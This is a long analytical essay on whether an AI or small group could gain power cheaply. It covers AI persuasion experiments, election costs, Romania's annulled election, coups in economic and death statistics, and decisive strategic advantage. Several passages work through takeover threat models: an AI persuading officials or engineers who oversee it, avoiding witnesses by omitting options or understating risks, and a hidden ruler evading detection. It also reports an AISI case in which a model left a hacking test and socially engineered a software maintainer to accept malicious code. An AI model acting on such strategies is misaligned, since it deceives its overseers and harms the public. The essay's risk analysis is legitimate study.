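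In general elections, campaign contact during the last two months moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, and they think the data could support one in 175 at most. The average effect in their nine new experiments was also zero.

Party loyalty is probably the main reason campaign contact has little effect in general elections. By the autumn, voters have already heard the arguments they care about from the news, and most of them choose by the party label on the ballot. On ballot measures, which have no party label, contact moved the result by about 3 points.

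Campaigns can also shift opinion long before a general election. The immediate effect is about 2 points, but it had disappeared in the two studies that measured it again later. The other exception is careful targeting. Early in the 2016 campaign, one organization ran experiments to find out which voters were open to persuasion, then concentrated on them. According to Kalla and Broockman's *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, this won it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than its usual methods would have. But this approach takes a large and skilled organization, and the organization found persuadable groups only in some elections.

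### Conversations with AI

AI models do far better than this in experiments. In 2025 a team led by Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and AISI, had more than 42,000 people in Britain each talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Opinions moved by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*). A conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. Models that gave more facts persuaded more people, while tailoring the argument to the person made little difference.

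Ten points is hard to judge without knowing what a campaign would have achieved with the same people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that two Claude models were about as persuasive as real campaign videos. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that newer models were more persuasive than campaign videos. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A conversation with an AI raised support for this by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

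On the minimum wage, AI moved opinion by about 14 points. The comparison with campaigning is weaker here because participants saw a blank page instead of the advertisement, due to a technical fault. Chen and colleagues therefore used an adjusted figure of 6 points from their earlier experiment.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

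| Persuader | Change in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They still lost after coaching in which they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

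The coached debaters tied with the AI only when the researchers made it write at about a debater's length and speed. Normally it answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

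So the AI won mainly by writing more. A campaign could in principle do the same by paying enough typists.

### Why the field results are so much smaller

Participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation and were paid for their time. An AI trying to influence an election would have to find people willing to listen.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens without that agreement. They divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, and another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

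Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On the full attitude scale, the open conversation's effect was only about 11 times as large. An AI that people already used every day changed opinion very little by slipping arguments into other conversations, perhaps because economic policy seldom came up.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues describe persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Suppose a campaign approaches *n* voters, a share *a* of them engage, and the conversation wins over a share *e* of those who engage. The campaign then gains *n* × *a* × *e* votes. Most AI experiments measure only *e*, because all participants engage.

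One figure for *a* comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026, when some campaigns used AI to text voters. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the voters replied. If a conversation with each of them had the 13-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, texting a million voters would win about 2,200 votes, or one for every 450 voters texted. That is between Kalla and Broockman's best guess of one in 800 and their upper figure of one in 175.

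The match is partly a coincidence, because lack of attention can't explain all of the field results. Where they could, Kalla and Broockman counted only the voters a campaign had reached, and in their own experiments canvassers talked to people on their doorsteps and still changed hardly any votes. The rest of the difference probably comes from what the persuaders were trying to change. It is easier to shift somebody's opinion of a tuition policy for ten minutes than to get a Republican to vote for a Democrat weeks later.

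In experiments, AI can shift views of candidates too. Researchers had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to an AI that favored one of the leading candidates in their country's election. Simon writes that this changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. But David Rand, one of the researchers, notes in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it.

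Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. About 90% of this was Republican money, yet Democrats beat their polls by around four points in key races. This result is weak evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. In addition, most of the money went on videos and images, which lack the back-and-forth that made AI persuasive in the experiments.

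Outside the laboratory, researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. According to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), the AI did better than 98% of the forum's users. It also lied freely, for instance by posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counselor. Linch takes this as a sign that experiments bound by ethical limits understate what a dishonest AI could do. But people on that forum had asked to hear arguments, so the result also fits the pattern in which AI persuades those who choose to listen.

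### The price of a close election

Yoon Suk Yeol won South Korea's 2022 presidential election by 247,077 votes, less than one percentage point. How much would it have cost to make him lose? It would have been enough to persuade 123,539 of his voters to switch to the runner-up, since each switch would have narrowed the margin by two votes.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that an AI can persuade a voter for between $48 and $74, including the cost of finding someone to talk to. Ordinary advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.68 each with computing costs. Offering people $1 lowered the cost per conversation to $2.64, and on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, it was about $2.39. In their experiment, support for the tuition policy was still about 5 points higher after five weeks, so they assume that 20 conversations win one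 vote (20 × $2.39 = $48 and 20 × $3.68 = $74).

At those prices, 123,539 votes would cost between $6 million and $9 million, roughly what Kokotajlo's imaginary AI would cost to run for a week. The price would double if the AI instead won over people who would otherwise have stayed at home, because each would change the margin by one vote instead of two.

These figures depend almost entirely on the assumption that 20 conversations win one vote. The table repeats the calculation with Kalla and Broockman's results for real campaigns. Their data are American, so applying them to South Korea is only an illustration.

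| Conversations per vote won | Cost per vote | Total cost | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $48–$74 | $6–9 million | 2.5 million |
| 175 | $418–$644 | $52–80 million | 22 million |
| 800 | $1,912–$2,944 | $236–364 million | 99 million |

South Korea had about 44 million eligible voters. If each vote takes 800 conversations to win, the AI would have to talk to every voter more than twice, a requirement that more spending would not remove.

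Even on the most favorable assumption, a campaign would have trouble getting enough people to talk to a chatbot. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues offered to pay people on Meta's platforms, 8,253 users saw the advertisement and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If every eligible South Korean had seen it and responded at the same rate, there would have been about 390,000 conversations. At 20 conversations per vote, that is 19,500 votes, less than a sixth of the number needed. A campaign could repeat the advertisement or pay people more, but it would be spending money on the people least interested in talking.

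Some elections are decided by far fewer votes. In 2020, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes combined. If about 21,500 of his voters there had switched, the electoral college would have tied and the House of Representatives would have chosen the president. By the optimistic estimate, winning that many votes would cost between $1.0 million and $1.6 million. But nobody knew beforehand that these three states would decide the election. Even reaching everyone who voted in them would have won only about 5,200 votes at the paid advertisement's response rate.

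Chen, Kalla and colleagues put the cost of ordinary advertising at $100 per vote, but comparing that with these figures for AI is quite unfair to advertising. They assumed that a video keeps only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, but that a chatbot keeps all of its effect. The median expert expected videos to keep 14%, which would lower the cost of a vote won by advertising to about $7.

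Timing also limits how much influence an AI could gain through persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign therefore loses most of its gains if it talks to voters early, but if it waits until the last weeks, it reaches them when party loyalty is strongest.

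Rival campaigns can use AI too, which further reduces the influence calculated above. Kalla and Broockman's average of zero does not already reflect rival campaigns canceling each other out, because their experiments compared voters whom one campaign contacted with voters it did not, and the other side did not know which were which. If both sides have equally persuasive AI, neither gains much. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence might then pass to the companies that build the models, since they could decide which positions their models argue for.

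### Romania's annulled election

Courts and governments can also respond to a campaign of persuasion. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. Most polls had put him below 10%, and he declared spending nothing on his campaign. He had become popular largely through TikTok videos.

On 4 December the president declassified intelligence documents about the campaign. They described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, and one user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. The documents suggested that a foreign state was involved and compared the methods with Russia's. Two days later the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the runoff, which was due that weekend.

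If the $381,000 had won all of Georgescu's 2.1 million votes, each would have cost 18 cents. If it had won only 1% of them, each would have cost $18, still well below the estimates for chatbots. The network didn't need to persuade anyone to start a conversation, because TikTok's software was already selecting what people watched. Georgescu also had no party, and voters faced a long list of candidates, so party labels guided them less than in an American general election.

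But nobody knows how many votes the videos changed, or whether the payments made much difference. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, so he could have lost almost a sixth of his votes and still reached the runoff. The evidence of foreign control was also disputed. Romanian journalists reported that a governing party had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping him.

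In March 2025 the authorities barred Georgescu from the new election. George Simion, a nationalist who supported him, won 41% in the first round in May but lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, who won 53.6%. The size of Simion's vote suggests that much of the discontent did not depend on a network of fake accounts.

The court's decision stopped Georgescu from gaining office through an apparently cheap campaign, but it also threw out more than nine million people's votes. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises European governments, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election on the basis of classified intelligence alone. A campaign that can't win an election might still provoke a response that damages trust in elections, though this would not give its backers control of the government.

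### Persuading a few people

Nine judges annulled the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election. Persuading a majority of them would have been enough to decide who would govern, and in many takeovers in earlier centuries it was also enough to persuade a few people. Despite winning millions of votes, Hitler could not become chancellor until Hindenburg agreed to appoint him. At Plassey, Clive needed Mir Jafar's support more than another thousand soldiers.

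An AI seeking power cheaply would do better to persuade a few people who hold office or oversee the AI than to persuade the public. Getting their attention may be easy, since a minister who uses an AI adviser starts the conversation, as does an engineer who asks a model to explain its own test results. Finding people to talk to accounts for most of the election costs, while the computing for each conversation cost Chen, Kalla and colleagues about five cents.

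When the target is an official, it also doesn't matter much that the effect of persuasion fades. A voter has to stay persuaded until election day, but an official may only have to sign an appointment or approve the release of a new model, and changing his mind a month later may not undo that decision.

However, the experiments are a poor guide to whether such people would agree. Hackenburg and colleagues studied paid volunteers talking to strangers about policies they had no power over. Nobody in the conversation argued the other side, and nobody risked their job or a prison sentence. Officials have colleagues, lawyers and rivals who will tell them they are making a mistake.

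Persuading someone to act may also differ from changing their opinion. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to a children's charity. Compared with a control group, people who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more, and people who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI can also get people to take actions such as signing petitions. But the conversations that changed opinions most weren't necessarily the ones that changed behavior, and donating an extra 21 pence is much easier than disobeying a superior.

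A high average success rate also helps less when an AI needs to persuade particular people. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose, very generously, that an AI had the same success with officials, and that their decisions were independent. If it needed five particular officials to agree, its chance of persuading them all would be 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%. If it needed only one of the five, its chance would be 96%.

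An institution is much easier to influence when one person can make a decision alone than when several must approve it. Each failed attempt also leaves a witness. If every official who refused had even a one in three chance of reporting the conversation, an AI that needed five officials to agree would probably be exposed before it succeeded.

An AI adviser might avoid witnesses by never openly arguing for what it wants. It could leave out an option, or describe a risk as slightly smaller than it is. The covert chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues is the nearest thing to a test of this, and it changed opinions very little. However, it was trying to change views that people already held. An official who asks an AI an unfamiliar technical question may have no view to defend and no quick way to check the answer.

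In the summer of 2026, AISI found that a model that was supposed to solve a hacking challenge had gone outside the test and tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Without being told to persuade anyone, the model picked out the one person whose approval it needed, the project's maintainer, and tried to win them over with social engineering, meaning deception aimed at people instead of machines, according to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

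## Do coups show up in economic and casualty statistics?

The argument that a takeover could require few resources ends with the claim that figures for output and deaths would not reveal it. Nobody has data on covert takeovers that could test this. Coups are the closest substitute, because there have been hundreds and economists have estimated their effect on growth.

### What coups do to output

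Economic growth averaged just over 1% in years with a coup attempt and 4% in the same countries' ordinary years, according to *Political Fragility*, an IMF working paper (Aya and Tucker, 2026). Its data cover 213 countries between 1970 and 2023 and include 308 coup attempts, of which 148 succeeded.

That gap could be misleading, because coups happen mostly in poor and troubled countries at bad times. Aya and Tucker therefore use entropy balancing, which gives extra weight to the years without coups that most resemble the years with them. Life expectancy, for example, averaged 56 years in the coup cases and 67 in the rest, and the weighting lowers the second average to 57. They also match the two groups on natural resources, trade, population growth and the number of recent coups. On this comparison, a coup lowers growth by 2.3 percentage points in the same year, for example from 4% to 1.7%,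 and by about 5 points in total over the next five years.

The result holds up fairly well when the method changes. Limiting the influence of extreme growth rates shrinks it to 1.5 points, and matching countries on their condition in the year before the coup, including income per person, raises it to 3.1.

Grier, Grier and Moncrieff (2025), in *Uncertain Times*, find a larger loss. Five years after a successful coup, income per person is 10% to 12% lower than it would have been, with no sign of recovery by then. They compare changes in income between countries that had coups and countries that did not. Their "doubly robust" method combines a model of which countries have coups with a model of how incomes would otherwise have changed, and it works if either model is right. They trace most of the loss to lower investment, a weaker rule of law and more repression.

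Countries where a coup succeeded may be better compared with countries where one failed than with countries where nobody tried, since a failed attempt also shows that somebody thought the government could be overthrown. *Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson 2016) compares successful and failed attempts between 1955 and 2001. Whether a coup succeeds often depends on luck, such as whether a king denounces the plotters on television, and such luck has little to do with the country's economic prospects.

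He finds that the effect depends on the kind of government overthrown. In countries with recent experience of democracy, a successful coup lowered income per person by about 14% over a decade, or by 1 to 1.3 percentage points of growth a year. In autocracies, his main estimate is a gain of about 8%, but it is less robust, and he regards the effect as unclear. He thinks a coup is often just how an autocracy changes leaders, while a coup against a democracy also changes its institutions.

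An earlier paper, *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990), found little evidence that coups slowed income growth in 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. It estimated the effects of income on coups and of coups on income together, so as not to mistake one for the other. It also found that poverty made coups much more likely, and that a coup made further coups more likely.

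### Why the estimates differ

Aya and Tucker's data include failed coup attempts, which make up more than half of the total, while Grier and colleagues look only at successful coups. In Aya and Tucker's data, successful coups did more damage than failed ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Meyersson compares successful coups with failed ones, so his figures leave out any harm common to both. Suppose a failed coup lowers income by 6% and a successful one lowers it by 16%. Comparing successful coups with years without a coup attempt would show a loss of 16%, but Meyersson's comparison would show a loss of 10 percentage points. His figures therefore measure the effect of a coup's success, given that it was attempted.

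The average effect also depends on what kinds of governments are overthrown. According to Meyersson, around a quarter of successful coups since 1950 overthrew democracies. If those coups lower income by 14% and the rest raise it by 8%, the average is a gain of 2.5%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. That could explain why Londregan and Poole found so little effect when they pooled all coups. The pooled effect in Meyersson's data is also small and statistically insignificant.

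But Aya and Tucker do not find his pattern. In their data, growth in the year of a coup falls by 2.9 points in former democracies and 2.5 in former autocracies, but after five years the democracies have lost less. Few coups in their sample were against democracies, so they can't say much about the difference.

Another possible reason is that foreign responses to coups have changed. Londregan and Poole's data end in 1982, when the superpowers often welcomed a coup that brought their side to power. Since the end of the Cold War, foreign governments and regional organizations have been more willing to punish plotters, which may have made recent coups more economically damaging.

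How long the damage lasts depends on whether there is another coup. When Aya and Tucker exclude repeat coups within five years, the lasting effect disappears. They see this as a sign that continuing instability keeps output down, which fits Londregan and Poole's finding that one coup makes the next more likely. A country that has a single coup and then settles down may lose little more than a year's growth.

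According to most of the recent evidence, coups reduce output by an amount that is large for the people who live through them. This does not establish whether an outsider could infer a coup from the output figures.

### Inferring a coup from falling output

In Aya and Tucker's data, output fell in 32% of the years with a coup attempt and in 16% of the years without one. They record at least one attempt in 251 country-years (one country in one year). With 213 countries over 54 years, that is about 2% of all country-years.

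Now imagine 10,000 country-years with the same proportions.

| | Output fell | Output did not fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempt | 64 | 136 | 200 |
| No coup attempt | 1,568 | 8,232 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,632 | 8,368 | 10,000 |

Output fell in 1,632 of these country-years, and only 64 of them had a coup attempt. The probability of a coup, given that output fell, is

(0.32 × 0.02) / (0.32 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.98) = 0.0064 / 0.1632 ≈ 3.9%.

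If someone raised the alarm whenever output fell, about 96% of the alarms would be false, and they would still miss 136 of the 200 coups. The average effect can be real and statistically very secure but useless for detecting coups, because recessions, droughts and falls in export prices are much more common than coups. Growth also varies widely. The middle 90% of growth rates in Aya and Tucker's data run from −4.1% to 11.1%, so a country can easily be 2.3 points below its usual rate for some other reason.

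Falling output is an even less reliable warning sign in countries where coups are rare. It roughly doubles the odds of a coup, whatever they were before. If an established democracy has a one in 1,000 chance of a coup attempt in a given year, a year of falling output raises that only to about one in 500.

Recessions also make coups more likely, which explains some of the link between falling output and coups. In Aya and Tucker's data, growth had already slowed to 2.7% in the year before a coup. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, a study of coups in autocracies, finds that a recession raises the chance of an attempt in the following year by 47%, for example from 2% to about 3%. A recession is therefore weak evidence both that a coup is coming and that one has already happened, and growth figures alone can't distinguish the two.

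Investment may be a better signal than total output. Aya and Tucker estimate that investment growth is 14.3 percentage points lower in the year of a coup, while growth in household consumption is only 2.3 points lower. But investment swings much more than output in ordinary years, so an observer would need to know how often investment growth drops that much without a coup.

Share prices react faster than any of these figures, and can reflect information that the public doesn't have. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) studied multinational companies that stood to benefit if American-backed coups removed the foreign governments that had taken their property. When American officials secretly authorized a coup, the shares of a fully nationalized company rose an average of 9% more than expected over four days, and more than 13% over 16 days. The authorizations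 moved prices more in total than the coups themselves.

Somebody who knew about the plans had presumably traded on them or told others who did. But Dube and colleagues knew which days to look at because the documents had since become public. An investor at the time who saw one company's shares rise by 9% would have first suspected ordinary business news. Such leaks are a greater risk for human plotters, who have to tell other people their plans. An AI that told no one about its planned takeover would give traders nothing to act on unless they noticed its preparations.

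### Figures from the new government

After a successful coup, the new rulers control the office that publishes the growth figures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth with satellite measurements of night-time light, which rises with economic activity and is hard to fake. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of this work, he used data from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, even after he accounted for other differences between countries. He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

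Suppose a democracy that reports its growth honestly has a coup, and its true growth falls from 4% to 1.7%. If the new rulers exaggerate growth by 35%, they report 2.3%. The reported fall is then 1.7 points instead of 2.3, which hides about a quarter of the loss. Most coups, though, replace one autocracy with another. If the old government also exaggerated by 35%, it would have reported 5.4% before the coup, and the reported fall would be 3.1 points, which is larger than the true one. To hide the loss, the new rulers would have to exaggerate more than the old ones did. Martinez finds that governments do exaggerate more when they have stronger reasons to or face weaker checks.

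This also affects the studies of coups, since they rely on official figures. Where a coup turned a democracy into an autocracy, the true loss may be larger than estimated.

Rulers can falsify some economic statistics more easily than others. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez says that the inflated figures are mostly for public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't check. Autocracies leave trade figures alone because their trading partners keep their own records. Aya and Tucker estimate that import growth is 5.5 points lower in the year of a coup. An outsider who distrusted a government's growth figures could therefore check its trading partners' records of what they sold to it, although imports also fall in ordinary recessions.

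### How much of the damage comes from people noticing?

Some of the economic loss from a coup comes from foreign sanctions rather than from the new rulers. According to Aya and Tucker, foreign governments impose new sanctions in 19% of country-years with a coup and 6% of those without one. A coup lowers growth in the same year by 1.4 percentage points if there are no financial sanctions and by 4.3 points if there are. Trade, travel, arms and military sanctions are also associated with significantly larger losses.

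A covert takeover would avoid the damage from sanctions, at least until someone discovered it, so growth figures would be even less useful for detecting one. Suppose a covert takeover raised the chance of falling output from 16% to only 18%. If such takeovers were as common as coups, a year of falling output would raise the probability that one had occurred from 2% to about 2.2%.

The sanctions estimate may exaggerate the difference because foreign governments choose which coups to punish. They may choose the most violent or disruptive ones, which would have done more economic damage anyway. 1.4 points is still more than half of the average loss, so sanctions can't explain all of it.

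Some of the remaining loss probably also comes from people's reactions to the coup. Companies postpone investments when they don't know who will be in power next year, families put off spending, workers strike and crowds block roads. *The Economic Impact of Political Instability and Mass Civil Protest* (Matta, Bleaney and Appleton, 2021) offers the most direct evidence about such reactions. It covers "regime crises" between 1970 and 2011, a category that includes coups, major constitutional changes and major government crises. Each country is compared with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other countries chosen to match its income before the crisis. The estimated effect is the gap in income between the two after the crisis.

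In 32 crises with mass protest, income per person was on average 4.3% below the synthetic control in the year of the crisis and 13.5% below by the fifth year. In eight crises without mass protest, it was 1.1% below in the first year and slightly above after that, but neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Production seems to carry on when nobody protests, which would suit someone hoping to take over a society quietly, but this finding rests on only eight cases that vary a lot. Over the five years after the crisis, income averaged about 6% below the synthetic control in the Gambia and 7% above it in Malaysia and Slovakia. The eight also include Australia and Ireland, neither of which had a coup in this period. In such countries, the mildness of the crisis may explain both the lack of protest and the small economic shock, a possibility Matta and colleagues raise. They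 also find losses after crises with demonstrations or riots but no strikes, so working days lost to strikes can't explain the whole effect.

A takeover can do damage even if its backers stay secret. *The Consequences of CIA-Sponsored Regime Change in Latin America* (Absher, Grier and Grier, 2024) examines five CIA-sponsored changes of government, in Ecuador, Brazil, Chile, Bolivia and Panama. Five years later, income per person was on average 10% lower than it would otherwise have been, similar to the loss Grier and colleagues find for successful coups in general. Freedom of expression, civil liberties and the rule of law had declined by 20% to 35%. The CIA hid its role, but the changes of president were public. Similarly, if an AI secretly backed a faction, people might not know about the AI, but they would still react to what the faction did in office.

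An AI that secretly directed a government already in office would give people less to react to. The argument about statistics depends on other people's reactions not disrupting production. The evidence on sanctions and protest makes this more plausible for a takeover that nobody sees, but can't establish it. Aya and Tucker use Powell and Thyne's list of coups, which includes only overt attempts, so a successful secret takeover would appear in the data as a year without a coup.

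We also can't infer from the data what a hidden ruler would do with its power. Grier and colleagues attribute part of the loss after coups to weaker rule of law and greater repression, which result from how the new rulers govern. A hidden ruler that began taking property or diverting electricity from factories would damage output even if nobody knew it was there. But if it took control during an AI boom, it could do this without output falling. If AI added 3 percentage points to growth and the hidden ruler's decisions subtracted 2, official figures would still show growth rising by 1 point.

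### Deaths during a coup

Death statistics would reveal very few coups. *Will there be blood?* (De Bruin 2019) covers 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which just under half killed anyone. Even when a coup is fatal, the deaths are usually too few to notice in national figures. In a country of 10 million where 1% of people die each year, about 270 die every day. A coup that killed 20 people, roughly the toll in Gabon in 1964, would add about as many deaths as the country normally has in two hours.

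Singh found that officers in a coup try hard not to shoot at each other. De Bruin, in *Coups, protests, and violence*, adds that the plotters can lose support if there is bloodshed, because even officers on their side may worry that fighting within the army will ruin its cohesion. Coups by senior officers kill fewer people than coups by junior officers and enlisted men, which fits Singh's finding that generals can more easily convince others that they have already won.

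The ruler's choices also affect how bloody a coup is. Coups against military governments are less bloody than coups against civilian dictators. De Bruin thinks military rulers are better at judging whether a coup will succeed and care more about the harm fighting would do to the army. Military rulers also tend to fare better than other dictators after losing office, so they have less reason to fight to the end.

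Once the plotters hold power, they no longer have these reasons for restraint. They face civilian opponents instead of undecided officers, and they have little time to frighten off anyone who might try to remove them. De Bruin writes that since the end of the Cold War, repression has tended to decline after coups that led to more democratic governments and become more likely after those that produced new dictatorships. Myanmar's army took power in a morning, and the war that followed has killed about 100,000 people.

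### Indonesia and Chile

The largest killing of this kind took place in Indonesia. On the night of 30 September 1965, a group of soldiers tried to kidnap the army's leading generals and killed six of them. Their movement collapsed within about two days. The army, under General Suharto, blamed the Communist Party, which had about three million members. Over the next six months, soldiers and civilian militias killed people they accused of being Communists. In March 1966 President Sukarno signed an order giving Suharto sweeping powers, and Suharto ruled until 1998.

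*New Findings on the Indonesian Killings of 1965–66* (Chandra 2017) puts the consensus estimate at about 500,000 deaths, or about one in 200 of Indonesia's roughly 100 million people. A reasonable guess for a poor country at the time is that 2% of the population died in an ordinary year. At that rate, the killings would have raised the number of deaths over a year by a quarter. An increase that large would almost certainly have shown up in the statistics of a country that registered its deaths properly.

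Chandra writes that for half a century, estimates of the death toll from Indonesia's 1965-66 killings rested entirely on anecdotal accounts rather than statistics. He used census data to estimate how many people were missing from East Java, one of the four worst-affected provinces. The project's premise, according to *Mapping the 1965-66 killings in East Java* in Inside Indonesia, was that half a million deaths should be visible in a comparison of censuses from before and after.

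However, the comparison can't separate deaths from changes in births and migration, as Chandra and White (2019) warn about their similar estimates for Central Java. A district's population could have fallen because soldiers killed people, because people fled, or because couples had fewer children that year. One of the areas with a large decline was near the headquarters of the army's special forces, who played a key role in the killings. So the census figures are most informative to someone who already knows roughly what happened and where.

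Chile's army, navy, air force and police overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973, and the regime they set up lasted 17 years. Official commissions later counted about 3,200 people whom it killed or made disappear, around half of them in the last months of 1973. Roughly 80,000 of Chile's 10 million or so people died in an ordinary year, so the killings raised the 1973 total by about 2%. Even this increase did not fully appear in the records at the time, because the security forces hid many of the bodies. Death statistics also leave out people who survived torture. *The Influence of Pinochet on the Chilean Miracle* (Escalante, 2022) reports that an official inquiry documented 38,254 political prisoners whom the regime tortured.

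Judged by economic growth alone, Chile would seem to have been hit harder than Indonesia, although the Indonesian army killed more than a hundred times as many people as the Chilean regime did. By the usual estimates, Indonesia's output still grew slowly in both 1965 and 1966, during the killings. Escalante compares Chile with a synthetic control built from other Latin American countries, Spain and Portugal, and finds that Chile's income per person stayed below the control's for about fifteen years after the coup.

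It is hard to say how much of Chile's loss was due to the coup. Output was already falling quickly under Allende, inflation had reached 600%, and the budget deficit was around 20% of GDP. Escalante attributes the decline in the first two years after the coup to Allende's policies, but doubts that they could explain fifteen years of poor performance. Matta and colleagues estimate that income in 1973 was about 9% below their own synthetic control. Since the coup came in September, much of that gap must have opened before it. Someone with only the annual figures could have seen that the country was in deep trouble, but not whether the army had caused the trouble or used it as a reason to take over.

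Indonesia's army killed so many people partly because it faced a mass party that might have organized resistance. A hidden ruler would have no reason to kill opponents who did not know it existed, so a normal death toll would be weak evidence that nobody had taken control. A normal death toll would also be a poor guide to what would happen if people discovered the ruler and tried to remove it. Indonesia's death statistics from before October 1965 gave no sign of the killings that began that month.

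## Does control of one state or AI laboratory lead to control of the world?

Coup plotters, elected leaders and conquistadors took over only a country or a region. An AI or a small group would need much more power to gain decisive influence over the whole world. Kokotajlo says that two other writers on AI, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, think it would take more power than everyone else has combined. If so, the AI or group would have to start out as a major power, like the United States or China, or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while.

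Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has a guest section by Paul Christiano. He argues that a small group with a new technology usually sells it, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. A group that kept it secret would still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage was enormous. He calculates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thinks is conceivable but unlikely.

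That increase would turn $1 billion into $10 trillion, or about an eighth of gross world product in 2014. This is well short of "more than everyone else combined", and Christiano himself called it a modest fraction of world output. AI companies have grown a lot since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. To reach an eighth of today's gross world product, or $16 trillion, it would have to become 400 times as productive, which is still a huge increase but 25 times smaller than the one Christiano had in mind.

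In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace questions how much intelligence can achieve alone, arguing that people are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and work together. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of his time. An AI somewhat smarter than a person might likewise speed up one project without outdoing a whole society. Its owners would also collect the money it earned, and people might not trust it with much. But Grace thinks AI systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could take over, so in her view the outcome depends on how much AI labor there is and how much of it goes toward gaining power.

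Kokotajlo replies that someone trying to take control can use other people's strength. In a comment under Grace's post, he writes that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which has an AI as its strategic adviser, and that the AI might somehow be in charge when the war ends. The winning side might need to be as strong as its opponents, but the AI could get nearly all of that strength from its allies, as Cortés did in Mexico. Christiano calculates what a team would need of its own, so both of them could be right.

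Others accept the demanding standard and think AI could meet it. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems could defeat the combined forces of the world.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Such an attacker would have what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technology and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor with this advantage could choose not to use it. If the actor did use it, the result might be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

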